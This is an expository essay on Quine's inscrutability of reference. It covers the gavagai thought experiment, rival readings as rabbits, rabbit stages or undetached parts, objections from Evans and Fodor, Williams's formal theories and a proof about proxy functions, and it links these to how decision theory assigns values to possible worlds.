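# Gavagai, proxy functions and which objects an agent values

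## Radical translation and the question about values

The inscrutability of reference is the thesis that no fact settles which things a speaker's words refer to. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) argued for it with "gavagai", a word from an invented language that a linguist is trying to translate. He also had a more general argument, in which a rule called a "proxy function" replaces every object a theory is about with some other object while every true sentence stays true. Both arguments are about language, but they also bear on what agents want, because wants seem to be about things. A woman who wants her rabbit to live through the night seems to want something for that particular animal. If nothing fixes which objects her words refer to, we can ask whether anything fixes which objects her wants are about.

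### A linguist with no interpreter

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a field linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. Real translators almost always have more help. Frisian and English share cognate words, Hungarian and English lack these but share a culture and a stock of traditional equivalents, and even a remote language can usually be reached through a chain of interpreters. Quine calls translation without any of this help radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what is going on around the speaker (strictly, what strikes the speaker's eyes and ears) and how the speaker behaves, in speech and otherwise.

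A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that are correctly translated as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so the linguist can't learn just by listening that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and record whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

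The linguist has to recognize when a speaker agrees, and gestures are a poor guide because a nod means refusal in some places. Suppose the speaker usually answers "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist suspects that these mean "yes" and "no" but can't tell which is which. Quine suggests two experiments. First, the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back as questions. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so the usual reply is probably "yes". Second, the linguist can answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one the speaker takes more calmly. Neither experiment is conclusive, but they give the linguist a working hypothesis, which the linguist can discard if everything built on it goes badly.

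The linguist also needs to know that the rabbit prompts the "yes". If the question were whether somebody is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker would say "yes" all day, whether or not a rabbit was there. The linguist can check by asking, changing the scene, and asking again. If the answer changes, the change of scene caused it. Quine builds this test into a definition. He takes a stimulation to be a short stretch of sensory input, such as a changing pattern of light on the eye between one blindfolding and the next. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker if there is some other stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent if asked after *s′*, and then assent if asked again after *s*. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. Quine uses light on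 the eye rather than rabbits because a good enough counterfeit would get the same "yes", while a real rabbit in bad light might not.

With this method the linguist can find that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have nearly the same stimulus meaning, an ordinary inductive finding that further cases could overturn. The linguist can also identify certain logical words. An expression is a negation if adding it to a short sentence turns the speaker's "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes", and it is an "and" if the speaker accepts the compound just when he accepts each part. The linguist can pick out sentences that the speaker will accept whatever is happening. The linguist can also find out whether the speaker accepts and rejects two sentences of his own language in the same circumstances, as an English speaker does with "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man", without being able to translate either one.

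All of these results concern whole sentences. To produce a dictionary, the linguist must divide the utterances into recurring pieces, treat these as words, and match them with English words and constructions so that whole sentences are translated correctly. Quine calls these matchings analytical hypotheses, and he thinks they go beyond anything in the speaker's dispositions to speak. The linguist can match the sentence "Gavagai" (written with a capital) with the sentence "Rabbit" without settling what the word "gavagai" is true of. The speaker's answers so far fit rabbits, brief stages of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts equally well.

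Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, think that psychologists who study how children learn words often misread Quine's problem as one of having too many candidate meanings. They use a mathematical model to show why the number doesn't matter much. Their idealised learner hears a word many times, infers a set of possible meanings each time, and keeps only those that have come up every time. They prove that such a learner can find the one true meaning in finite time even from infinitely many candidates, provided every wrong meaning has some chance of failing to come up. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts break that condition, because wherever there is one there is the other. On their account, the learner can then succeed only by finding some meanings more plausible than others from the start. They also assume that each word has a single true meaning,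 which Quine came to doubt.

### Words, things and worlds

A few terms make it possible to state the gap between sentence and word exactly. The examples here involve a farmer who has two rabbits, Moss and Fern, and a dog called Rex. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things it stands for, so the name "Moss" refers to one of the rabbits. The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "is a rabbit" is the set of Moss and Fern. A domain is all the objects that a language or theory talks about. If the domain is the three animals, "everything is asleep" is true when all three are asleep, even if the farmer is awake. A reference scheme is a complete assignment of objects to names and of extensions to predicates.

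A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the truth condition of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The truth condition of "Moss is in her hutch" includes a world where Moss is in her hutch tonight and leaves out a world where she is out in the field. Anyone with a reference scheme can work out truth conditions from it. The scheme gives the referent of "Moss" and, for each world, the extension of "is in her hutch", which is the set of things the predicate applies to in that world. The sentence is true at a world exactly when the referent of "Moss" is in the predicate's extension at that world. Quine's linguist would have to work in the other direction, from facts about whole sentences to a reference scheme.

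Stimulus meanings are not quite the same as truth conditions. A speaker would assent to "Gavagai" even if the only thing in the grass were a convincing dummy rabbit. But stimulus meanings and truth conditions both belong to whole sentences, so neither comes divided into words and the things they stand for.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

A question can stay open in two different ways. Quine gives an example of the more familiar one earlier in the same book. A passenger on a moving train glimpses something by the track that might be a stone or a crumpled piece of paper, and she can't go back and look. If the next stretch is full of boulders and shows little sign of people, she may guess that it was a stone, but she may well never find out. The question still has an answer, which somebody standing next to the object would have known.

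A similar question is whether the train, the track or anything else is absolutely at rest, and not just at rest relative to something. A physicist whose laws of motion treat frames of reference alike, including frames that move relative to one another, gives up the notion of absolute rest. As Quine observes, this is because it would be gratuitous to pick one frame and declare it the still one, though anyone could define absolute rest that way. Better instruments would not help, because there is no hidden answer to find.

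For Quine, a linguist who equates the sentence "Gavagai" with "There's a rabbit" has made a real hypothesis and may be wrong. But when the linguist goes on to match individual words with words, Quine denies that there is even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He treats the reference of "gavagai" like absolute rest, as something about which there is no fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* classes this as constitutive rather than epistemological scepticism, because the problem doesn't come from the linguist's limited abilities.

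That is a much stronger claim than the linguist's predicament seems to support. Evidence that fits more than one theory is common in every science, and nobody concludes from it that there are no facts about, say, molecules. Noam Chomsky raised this objection, asking why translation should be any worse off. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine agreed that translation has the ordinary problem but thought it had an extra one. He held that even after we choose a complete theory of nature, and so settle everything about molecules according to that theory, rival translations remain and nothing in the theory decides between them. Whether Quine is entitled to that extra step is one of the main disputes about his argument, and the story of the linguist doesn't settle it.

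### Wants as numbers on worlds

Beliefs and desires have a standard representation of their own, which comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets it out compactly. An agent has a credence function, which gives her degrees of belief as probabilities, from 0 for what she is sure is false to 1 for what she is sure is true. She also has a value function, which assigns a number to each possible world according to how much she wants that world to be the actual one. Worlds with the same number make up an outcome. To assess an option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability on the supposition that she takes the option, and add up the products:

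U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O)

Here A is the option, O ranges over the outcomes, Cr_A is her credence supposing A, and V is the value function. The total is the option's expected value, and an option is rationally permissible if no other option has a higher expected value.

The numbers go to whole worlds and not to the things people say they want, such as tea or a bigger flat. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give a reason. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and would be no happier owning a cup locked in a safe, so the object of her desire seems to be a state of the world in which she drinks tea. Schwarz also describes a case in which assigning numbers to things gives the wrong result. Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, and buys the red more or less at random. She then refuses an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue. If her values attach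 only to mugs, no assignment makes sense of both choices. If she liked the red better, she had no reason to be undecided, and if she liked them equally, she should have taken the pound. Both choices make sense if the numbers attach to complete outcomes, because an outcome in which she gives up a mug she already owns can have a lower number than one in which she never had it.

It is raining on the smallholding, and Moss's keeper has to decide whether to go out and shut the gate. She has credence 0.2 that a fox will come tonight. If it comes and the gate is open, Moss will die. Going out won't affect whether the fox comes or give her evidence about it, so a dispute in decision theory about how to calculate Cr_A makes no difference here.

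| | Fox comes (credence 0.2) | No fox (credence 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the gate | Moss lives, keeper wet: 9 | Moss lives, keeper wet: 9 |
| Stay indoors | Moss dies, keeper dry: 0 | Moss lives, keeper dry: 10 |

Shutting the gate has an expected value of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 9 = 9, and staying indoors has an expected value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. So she should go out, although staying in would most likely have turned out better. If her credence in the fox had been 0.05, staying in would have had an expected value of 9.5, and she should have stayed in, with the same values as before. Her choice depends on both her credences and her values, so nobody can infer her values from a single choice alone.

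### Two questions about the keeper

The arithmetic used two credences and a few numbers. Moss came in only through the English words in the table, which describe the world each number belongs to. Suppose someone gives those words a new reference scheme, in which "Moss" stands for something other than the rabbit, "lives" and "dies" have new extensions to match, and every sentence keeps its truth condition. It is unclear whether the keeper's preference survives. Her wish was about a rabbit, and the words that expressed it are now about something else. But she would still shut the same gate on the same night, because the two totals are the same. Part of the difficulty is saying which reinterpretations leave each number with the world it started with.

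Another question is whether there is a fact about which objects her preference concerns. Everyone would say that she cares about Moss, but the rival readings of "gavagai" apply to Moss too. What makes it the case that she cares about a whole enduring animal and not a succession of brief rabbit stages? Schwarz raises the general form of the problem in the opening chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If people are large swarms of particles, as many philosophers suppose, what about such a swarm could settle that it believes in extraterrestrial life? The same question arises about its wanting a rabbit to live. There might be a fact that we have trouble finding out, as with the stone by the railway line, or there might be no fact, as with absolute rest. Two people could agree on the exact value the keeper assigns to every possible world and still disagree about which is the case.

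## Rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts

The argument about what the word "gavagai" is true of depends on exactly what Quine means by rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts.

On the rabbit reading, "gavagai" is true of each whole rabbit, such as Moss, who is the same animal when her keeper feeds her on Monday and again on Tuesday. On the stage reading, it is true of each brief temporal segment of a rabbit, so Moss during the first second after noon is one rabbit stage and Moss during the next second is another. On the part reading, it is true of every part still attached to a rabbit, such as Moss's left ear, her front half or the tip of her tail. The restriction to attached parts ensures that such a part is present only when a rabbit is. If "gavagai" were also true of severed parts, the speaker ought to say it on seeing a lucky rabbit's foot on a key ring.

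In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine explains that the speaker's answers fit all three readings because wherever there is a whole rabbit there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, and neither occurs without a rabbit.

*Word and Object* adds two stranger candidates. "Gavagai" might name the rabbit fusion, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or rabbithood, the property all rabbits share. On either reading the word is a name, so it is not even settled that "gavagai" is a general term. Conversely, an apparent name might be a general term. Quine observes that "Bernard J. Ortcutt", the name of a dean, has the same stimulus meaning as a general term true of each of the dean's temporal segments. *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams's (2005) doctoral thesis, separates the fusion and rabbithood from the other candidates because they concern how a word applies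 to things, not which things it applies to.

### Pointing and asking

According to Quine, pointing can separate the readings only if the linguist also asks questions about identity or number. Anyone who points at Moss also points at a stage of Moss and at some of her parts. Pointing at her ear instead doesn't help, because that is still pointing at a rabbit and at a stage of one.

The linguist points at Moss the rabbit in the hutch in the morning and on the grass in the afternoon, and asks in the local language, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker says "Evet", which the linguist has already taken to mean "yes". The morning and afternoon stages are different, so the word is apparently not true of rabbit stages. The linguist then touches Moss's ear and her tail, asks again, and gets another "Evet". An ear is not a tail, so the word doesn't seem to be true of undetached rabbit parts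 either.

But the question contained a local expression that the linguist had translated as "the same", and that translation is one more analytical hypothesis. If the expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", then the linguist was asking whether the morning stage belongs to the same rabbit as the afternoon stage, and the correct answer is yes. The ear also belongs to the same rabbit as the tail. Quine points out that a linguist who translates the expression as "are stages of the same animal" will conclude from the same answers that gavagais are rabbit stages.

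The linguist can't fix the meaning of "same" before translating "gavagai", because "same" belongs to a group of interdependent expressions. This group, the apparatus of individuation, is what a language uses to count and identify things, and it also includes "another", articles, plurals and numerals. To find out which ending marks the plural, the linguist has to know what counts as one gavagai, and to find that out she needs to know which expression means "same". Quine adds that the speakers might get the same results with constructions so unlike English ones that any matching of the two would be largely arbitrary.

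Quine accepts that we can tell what a speaker, or even a dog, finds similar by seeing which responses carry over from one stimulation to another. But the linguist's question was about numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, and similarity doesn't settle that. If the speaker groups the morning sighting with the afternoon one, she might be recognising the same rabbit again or noting two rabbit stages that go together.

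Becoming bilingual does not help the linguist either. A bilingual linguist can introspect instead of running tests, and can translate more sentences directly, but still has to match words by analogy. Another bilingual could match them differently yet speak both languages exactly as the first does.

Within English, the problem has a solution. Quine suggests distinguishing "bachelor" from "part of a bachelor" by asking whether the speaker accepts "All bachelors are parts of bachelors and vice versa". This works only because nobody is questioning what "all" and "are" mean. In practice, field linguists settle on rabbits because they expect a short word to refer to a conspicuous whole. Quine regards this expectation as a rule of thumb that limits the choice, and thinks reliance on such rules is one reason people don't notice there was a choice.

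### Counting to two

The same adjustment works for counting. Suppose the linguist has found the local sentence for "There are two gavagai here". It amounts to the claim that there are an x and a y such that each is a gavagai and is here, x is not the same as y, and every gavagai here is the same as x or the same as y. The table gives a full translation on each reading.

| Local expression | Rabbit reading | Stage reading | Part reading |
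|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | whole rabbit | rabbit stage | undetached rabbit part |
| "is the same as" | is identical with | belongs to the same rabbit as | belongs to the same rabbit as |
| "There are two gavagai here" | There are whole rabbits x and y here; x is not identical with y; and every whole rabbit here is identical with x or with y. | There are rabbit stages x and y here; x does not belong to the same rabbit as y; and every rabbit stage here belongs to the same rabbit as x or as y. | There are undetached rabbit parts x and y here; x does not belong to the same rabbit as y; and every undetached rabbit part here belongs to the same rabbit as x or as y. |

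Suppose that Moss and Fern sit in the hutch for a minute, and that a stage lasts one second. The hutch then contains two rabbits and 120 rabbit stages. The stages fall into two groups of sixty, one for each rabbit. There are far more undetached rabbit parts, but they also fall into two groups. If Fern had been out in the field all along, there would be only one group of each, and all three translations would be false.

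This holds in general because every stage belongs to exactly one rabbit, and every rabbit here has at least one stage here. So if the stages are grouped by rabbit, there are exactly as many groups as rabbits, and a numeral gives the same answer whether it counts groups or animals. The same argument applies to undetached parts.

A linguist who reads "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" also has to reinterpret "same", because each rabbit has many parts. If "same" still means identity, "There are at least two gavagai here" is true when Moss is the only rabbit present, since she has two ears. A proxy function replaces objects one-to-one, so it would not require a change to "same".

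Quine was sure that adjustments like these could continue through a whole language, so that rival systems of translation would fit everything its speakers are disposed to say. He gave no worked example, explaining that we have only one system of translation for each known language and that building a rival would mean starting again from the beginning. He may well have been right, but two adjusted expressions are weak support for a claim about every sentence, and later philosophers looked for sentences on which the adjustments fail.

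### White feet and ears

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans identified a kind of sentence that challenges the reading of "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Williams presents the objection as a trilemma about the word "white" in *Gavagai again* (2007). A speaker who is shown a brown rabbit with one white foot and asked "White gavagai?" will say no. On the rabbit reading this is easy to explain because the rabbit isn't white and the foot isn't a rabbit. A linguist who prefers the part reading has to find an extension for "white" that also makes "no" the correct answer.

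If "white" is true of all and only the white things, then the brown rabbit's white foot is a white gavagai, because it is an undetached rabbit part, and the speaker should have said yes. If "white" is instead true of all and only the parts of white rabbits, the speaker's answer about the brown rabbit is correct, but no house is white, because no house is part of a white rabbit. The linguist might widen the extension to the parts of white things in general. Houses can then be white, but the brown rabbit's foot is itself a white thing, so its toes are parts of a white thing and therefore white gavagais.

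The alternative translations of "gavagai" and "white" each fit the speaker's answers when the words are used alone, but not when a question joins them. Evans tried several ways of defending Quine and showed that each failed, though he conceded at the end of the paper that some other way might succeed.

Jerry Fodor objects to the part reading in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). English speakers hold that nothing is both a rabbit and an ear. But if "rabbit" is true of every undetached part of a rabbit and "ear" is true of every undetached part of an ear, then both words are true of the tip of Moss's ear. "A is a rabbit and A is an ear", which English speakers reject, should therefore be true of something any of them can point to. Williams notes that changing the extension of "ear" won't help, because any plausible extension will include some parts of rabbits.

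Fodor's test relies on the word "and". John Lee, who reviewed the book for an online forum of linguists, doubted that Fodor could assume the linguist had already identified that word. Abbott (1995), in *Comments*, replied that Quine thought logical connectives translatable. Abbott is right about "and" between whole sentences. But Fodor also needs the two occurrences of "A" to pick out the same thing, and we use the apparatus of individuation to keep track of what is the same thing. Fodor's objection is therefore less independent of Quine's manoeuvre than it looks.

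### Worms, stages and dots

By then philosophers had argued for years over whether the odd readings could handle particular sentences, but nobody had written the readings out in detail. Williams does so for a fragment of English with names, predicates, "and", "not", "there is", and ways of talking about other times and other possible worlds. He borrows most of the machinery from a debate in metaphysics about how things last through time.

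In worm theory, which corresponds to the rabbit reading, a rabbit is a space-time worm, a four-dimensional object that extends from its birth to its death much as a road extends from one town to another. A whole worm is neither asleep nor awake, so Williams has to distinguish two kinds of predicate. "Moss is a rabbit" is true if the worm Moss is in the extension of "is a rabbit". "Moss is running" is true at a time if the slice of Moss at that time is in the extension of "is running". Even this ordinary reading has the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, nothing is in the extensions of both "white" and "rabbit", because the first contains slices and the second contains worms, although "white rabbit" still applies in the right cases.

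In stage theory, which Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley defend as an account of persistence, "rabbit" is true of the instantaneous slices themselves, and the name "Moss" refers to a slice. A slice exists only for an instant, so Williams needs some way to make sense of Moss's past. He adds a relation C_t, the temporal counterpart relation, which holds between two slices when they are slices of the same rabbit. The rule for other times is then:

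"At noon, Moss is running" is true if and only if there is some x such that C_t(Moss, x), x exists at noon, and x is in the extension of "is running".

Evans argued that the stage reading cannot account for tense. If a rabbit dies in the middle of a run, "A rabbit was running" is true afterwards, though that rabbit has no later stage for "was running" to be true of. Williams agrees with Crispin Wright and Mark Richard, who replied that the sentence can mean either that there is now a rabbit which was running earlier or that at some earlier time there was a rabbit running. The past stage is enough to make it true on the second meaning.

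Verbs that describe finished activities cause more difficulty. The truth of "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" depends on a whole stretch of time. It isn't enough that he was reading it at some moment yesterday, or that he finished it yesterday, since he might have read only the last page then. Slices are instantaneous, so Williams gives such predicates extensions that vary with the stretch of time. Stage theory then needs two kinds of predicate, as worm theory does.

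For counting, Williams reads "is the same as" as the counterpart relation C_t, which is Quine's "belongs to the same rabbit as". If Flopsy is in the hutch early on Tuesday and dies, and Mopsy then takes her place, there were two rabbits in the hutch on Tuesday, because no slice of Flopsy is a counterpart of a slice of Mopsy. C_t differs from identity only in strange cases, such as when Mopsy splits in two like an amoeba. A slice from before the split is a counterpart of every later slice, but slices of the two halves are not counterparts of each other. On one standard way of writing "exactly one" in logic, it is then true both that there was exactly one rabbit in the hutch that day and that there were exactly two. Williams rather likes this result, since counting things that split is confusing anyway.

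Nobody had worked out a theory for undetached parts, so Williams builds one, which he calls dot theory, by treating space the way stage theory treats time. "Rabbit" is true of dots, which are undetached rabbit parts too small to have parts of their own. A new relation, C_p, links each dot to the other dots in the same rabbit at the same moment. Sentences are true or false at a place as well as at a time.

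Dot theory avoids Evans's trilemma by letting the extension of "white" vary with what people are talking about. The three rules Evans considered each gave "white" one fixed extension. On Williams's rule, "white" is true of a dot if and only if the dot and its C_p-counterparts together have a white outer surface. When people are talking about rabbits, the counterparts of a dot in the white foot are all the dots in the rabbit, which is mostly brown, so the dot is not in the extension of "white". When they are talking about feet, its counterparts are the dots in the foot, which is white, so the dot is in the extension.

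Stage theorists already had a use for this, though it may look like a trick. If a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old, the statue and the clay now share a slice. Sider allows for two temporal counterpart relations, one for statues and one for lumps of clay, and which one applies depends on the conversation. So "The statue is exactly 35 years old" and "The clay is millions of years old" can both be true of a single slice. But "Something is both exactly 35 years old and millions of years old" will then also be true in some odd conversation. Williams advises the stage theorist to admit this, and thinks the sentence sounds acceptable with "as a statue" and "as a lump of clay" added.

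Fodor's sentence is harder to deal with. If "rabbit" and "ear" have fixed extensions, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true in dot theory. Williams can let these extensions vary with context as well, so that "rabbit" is true of a dot only if the dot and its counterparts make up a rabbit. Then no dot is a rabbit while the talk is about ears, and no single context makes the sentence true. But the context can change in the middle of a sentence, and "ear" ought to make ear-counterparts relevant just as "clay" makes clay-counterparts relevant. Williams finds no principled way to prevent this. If somebody tugs at a rabbit's ear and says that it is a white ear and also a mostly black rabbit, we would take this for a pun, but in dot theory it is simply true.

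### What the readings cost

The stage reading has no comparable problem, because the sentence that corresponds to Fodor's, "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", doesn't sound wrong to most people. Williams concludes that worm theory and stage theory predict the same pattern of assent and dissent in all but obscure contexts. Dot theory usually does well, but it implies that ordinary English speakers are wrong about whether a rabbit can be an ear. Williams treats this as a local fault in a mostly successful theory. The fault is serious for Quine's purposes, though, since the whole case for the part reading was that it fitted everything speakers would say.

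These results cover a fragment of English, and Williams doesn't think anyone could prove in general that the theories always agree. Someone might still find a sentence that is evidence against stages, as Fodor did for parts.

A critic could also accept that the stage reading fits but reject it as needlessly complicated. Stage theory has an extra relation, C_t, whose definition mentions rabbits, so it may seem that the linguist has to understand the ordinary reading before she can state the rival. Williams replies that worm theory contains the same information, less visibly. There are countless four-dimensional objects, including one that consists of Moss up to noon today and Fern from then on, and a worm theorist has to say which of them are rabbits. To do that, she has to say which slices go together, as C_t does. He concludes that the two theories are about equally simple.

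The same reply covers C_p, because a worm theorist also has to say which dots at a given moment make up one animal. So the extra relation doesn't count against the part reading. The problems with that reading are that the extension of almost every predicate has to shift with the topic of conversation, and that even then the reading gives the wrong result for Fodor's sentence.

Williams also assumes that past and future things are as real as present ones, that any things whatever together make up a further thing, and that every filled region of a rabbit's career contains a part of the rabbit. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. Some hold that a rabbit is wholly present at each moment of its life and has no temporal parts. If they are right, there are no rabbit stages for "gavagai" to be true of. Others think that nothing has parts at all, which would leave only the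 dots. But someone who accepts wholly present rabbits as well as worms and stages has just added another candidate, and still has to explain why "rabbit" picks it out.

Williams thinks it is harmless to leave the choice between worms and stages open. People don't learn the physical make-up of rabbits by introspection, and he sees no reason why they should learn the metaphysical nature of rabbits that way. The keeper who wants Moss to be alive in the morning can't tell by examining her wish whether it concerns an animal that extends over years or a present slice with a living counterpart tomorrow. Her wish is satisfied on the same mornings either way.

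## Proxy functions: changing every referent and keeping every truth

Philosophers had to test the stage and part readings of "gavagai" sentence by sentence, and the part reading failed on some sentences. Quine's other argument for the inscrutability of reference doesn't require such testing. It starts with a complete reference scheme and changes the referents by a single rule. A short proof then covers every sentence of the language at once.

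### Quine's rule

Quine states the argument in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), in a passage that Reynolds quotes and then attacks in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (1994). A proxy function is any explicit one-to-one function that assigns a replacement, called a proxy, to each object that a theory is about. "One-to-one" means that different objects get different proxies, and "explicit" means that anyone who can specify an object can also specify its proxy. If f is the function, f(x) is the proxy of x. Quine then reinterprets every predicate to match, so "is a rabbit", which was true of rabbits, is now true of the proxies of rabbits. If "is bigger than" was true of Rex and Moss, in that order, it is now true of their proxies in the same order. The sentences stay the same, and speakers go on accepting them in response to the same stimulations.

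One of Quine's examples is the cosmic complement, which replaces each physical object with the rest of the universe. Moss's proxy is everything except Moss, including Fern, the hutch and all the stars. "Moss" now refers to that enormous object, and "is a rabbit" is true of anything that consists of the whole universe minus one rabbit. "Moss is a rabbit" is still true, because the universe minus Moss is a thing of that kind. (The universe itself has nothing left over, so we can let it be its own proxy.)

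Replacing each object with its cosmic complement leaves the domain unchanged. Kemp (2017) points out in *Is Everything a Set?* that a theory that includes objects and their complements already includes everything the new scheme needs, and the words just swap referents. Other proxy functions do change the domain. Replacing each physical object with the set whose only member is that object turns a theory about animals into a theory about sets.

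The reasoning is older than Quine. Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, finds it in an 1893 argument by the German logician Gottlob Frege. Suppose we replace the numbers one-to-one with other objects, so that Julius Caesar, say, takes the place of 5. If we adjust the arithmetical vocabulary to match, every truth of arithmetic stays true.

Quine introduced the term "proxy function" in a 1964 essay about when a theory can do without some of its objects. The essay is reprinted in his *The Ways of Paradox and Other Essays*. One of its examples comes from Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to avoid treating 20°C as a peculiar object. He replaced "The temperature of this place is 20°C" with "The temperature in degrees centigrade of this place is 20", which mentions an ordinary number instead. The proxy function in this example maps 20°C to 20.

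In the same essay, Quine argues that the function has to be explicit, because genuinely replacing one set of objects with another requires specifying which object replaces which. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any theory that is true on some interpretation is also true on an interpretation about the natural numbers. But the proof doesn't in general specify which number replaces which object, so it doesn't supply a proxy function. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every theory could use numbers in place of its own objects.

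### Why rabbit stages are not proxies

Each rabbit has many stages, so no one-to-one rule can pair rabbits with all of them. That is why the stage reading needed a new translation of "same". If the linguist instead replaces each rabbit with just one stage, the first second of its life, the rule is one-to-one. Two rabbits then have exactly two proxies, so the linguist can keep the usual translations of "same" and the numerals.

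A proxy doesn't have to be where the rabbit is, unlike a rabbit stage or an undetached rabbit part. Moss's proxy could be a mountain or the number 7, provided that the meaning of every predicate changes by the same rule.

A proxy function also avoids the difficulties that Evans and Fodor found for the part reading, because the same f maps every predicate's old extension to its new one. An object is in the new extensions of both "white" and "gavagai" only if it is the proxy of something in both old ones, so a brown rabbit's white foot can't produce a white gavagai. Similarly, nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, so nothing is the proxy of both a rabbit and an ear. This reasoning requires f to be one-to-one, because a proxy shared by a rabbit and an ear would belong to both new extensions.

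### The proof

The proof applies to first-order languages, which have names, predicates, "not", "and", identity, and the quantifiers "something" and "everything", which range over the objects in a domain. Williams sets it out formally in his thesis. Let D be the domain, and let f be a permutation of D, which is a one-to-one rule that takes members of D to members of D and reaches all of them. Write |c| for the object that the old reference scheme assigns to a name c, and |P| for the extension it assigns to a predicate P. The new scheme, marked with a star, is:

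- |c|* = f(|c|)
- |P|* = the set of all f(a) such that a is in |P|
- for a two-place predicate R, |R|* = the set of all pairs ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ such that ⟨a, b⟩ is in |R|

A proof by induction shows that every sentence has the same truth value on both schemes. It first shows this for the simplest sentences, then shows that every way of building longer sentences preserves it.

A simple sentence such as "Pc" is true on the new scheme if and only if f(|c|) is in |P|*, which means that f(|c|) is the proxy of something in |P|. Because f is one-to-one, f(|c|) is the proxy of |c| and of nothing else. So f(|c|) is in |P|* exactly when |c| is in |P|, which is the condition for "Pc" to be true on the old scheme. The argument for two-place predicates is the same, with pairs in place of single objects.

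**Identity.** "c = d" is true on the old scheme when |c| and |d| are the same object, and true on the new scheme when f(|c|) and f(|d|) are the same object. Each object has only one proxy, so a true identity sentence stays true. If f is one-to-one, a false one also stays false. But if f took both Moss and Fern to Rex, "Moss is Fern" would become true.

Whether "not S" is true depends only on whether S is true, and whether "S and T" is true depends only on whether S and T are. If the parts keep their truth values, so does the whole.

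**Quantifiers.** "Something is asleep" contains the formula "x is asleep", which is neither true nor false until we say what x stands for. So we have to prove the slightly stronger claim that a formula is true on the old scheme when x stands for a if and only if it is true on the new scheme when x stands for f(a), and likewise for several variables. The steps above work for variables just as they do for names. Now take "Something is such that A(x)". If it is true on the old scheme, some object a makes A(x) true there, so f(a) makes A(x) true on the new scheme. Conversely, suppose some object b makes A(x) true on the new scheme. Because every member of D is a value of f, b is f(a) for some a, and that a makes A(x) true on the old scheme. "Everything is such that A(x)" is equivalent to "It is not the case that something is such that not A(x)", so it needs no separate treatment.

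Take the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let f(n) be n + 1. This rule is one-to-one, but 0 is not the proxy of any number. "Everything is a number" was true before the reinterpretation, but it is now false, because 0 is still in the domain and "is a number" now applies only to 1, 2, 3 and so on. We could repair this by removing 0, so that the quantifiers range only over proxies, or by adding the negative numbers, so that 0 is the proxy of −1. The problem can't arise in a finite domain, because a one-to-one rule from a finite set into itself always reaches every member.

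Quine did not always require proxy functions to be one-to-one. In the 1964 essay he wanted the number 20, for example, to replace both 20°C and 20 metres, although Nelson Goodman had argued for a one-to-one correspondence. This causes no problem as long as the theory uses temperatures and lengths in separate contexts and has no sentences about whether a temperature is the same thing as a length. But if the theory includes the sentence "20°C is identical with 20 metres", the replacement makes it true.

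### London, Everest and the Moon

Reynolds uses an example from Robert Kirk in which the proxy function f maps London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself. Suppose London and Lisbon are foggy today, and Everest and the Moon are not.

| Object | Is it foggy? | Its proxy | Is the proxy in the new extension of "is foggy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Yes | Mount Everest | Yes |
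| Mount Everest | No | The Moon | No |
| The Moon | No | London | No |
| Lisbon | Yes | Lisbon | Yes |

On the new scheme, "London" refers to Mount Everest, and "is foggy" applies to Everest exactly when London is foggy. London is foggy, so "London is foggy" is still true, even though the air on Everest is clear. "Mount Everest is foggy" is now about the Moon. The new "is foggy" doesn't apply to the Moon, because Everest isn't foggy, so the sentence is still false. "The Moon is larger than London" is now about London and Everest, in that order. The new "is larger than" applies to that pair because the Moon is larger than London, so the sentence is still true.

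Let f⁻¹(x) be the object whose proxy is x. On the new scheme, "is foggy" is true of x if and only if f⁻¹(x) is foggy. So "London is foggy" is true if and only if f⁻¹(f(London)), which is London, is foggy.

The sentence "'London' refers to London" is true on both schemes, so English speakers' acceptance of it can't rule out the new one, though something else might. As Kemp notes, "refers to" is itself a two-place predicate, and we can reinterpret it along with the others. It was true of the word "London" and the city, and under the new scheme it is true of the word "London" and Mount Everest, since words are their own proxies and Mount Everest is the city's proxy.

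### Keeping truth conditions as well

Two sentences can have the same truth value without meaning the same thing, as "London is foggy" and "Lisbon is foggy" do today, when both are true. A much better test of sameness in meaning is whether a sentence keeps its truth condition.

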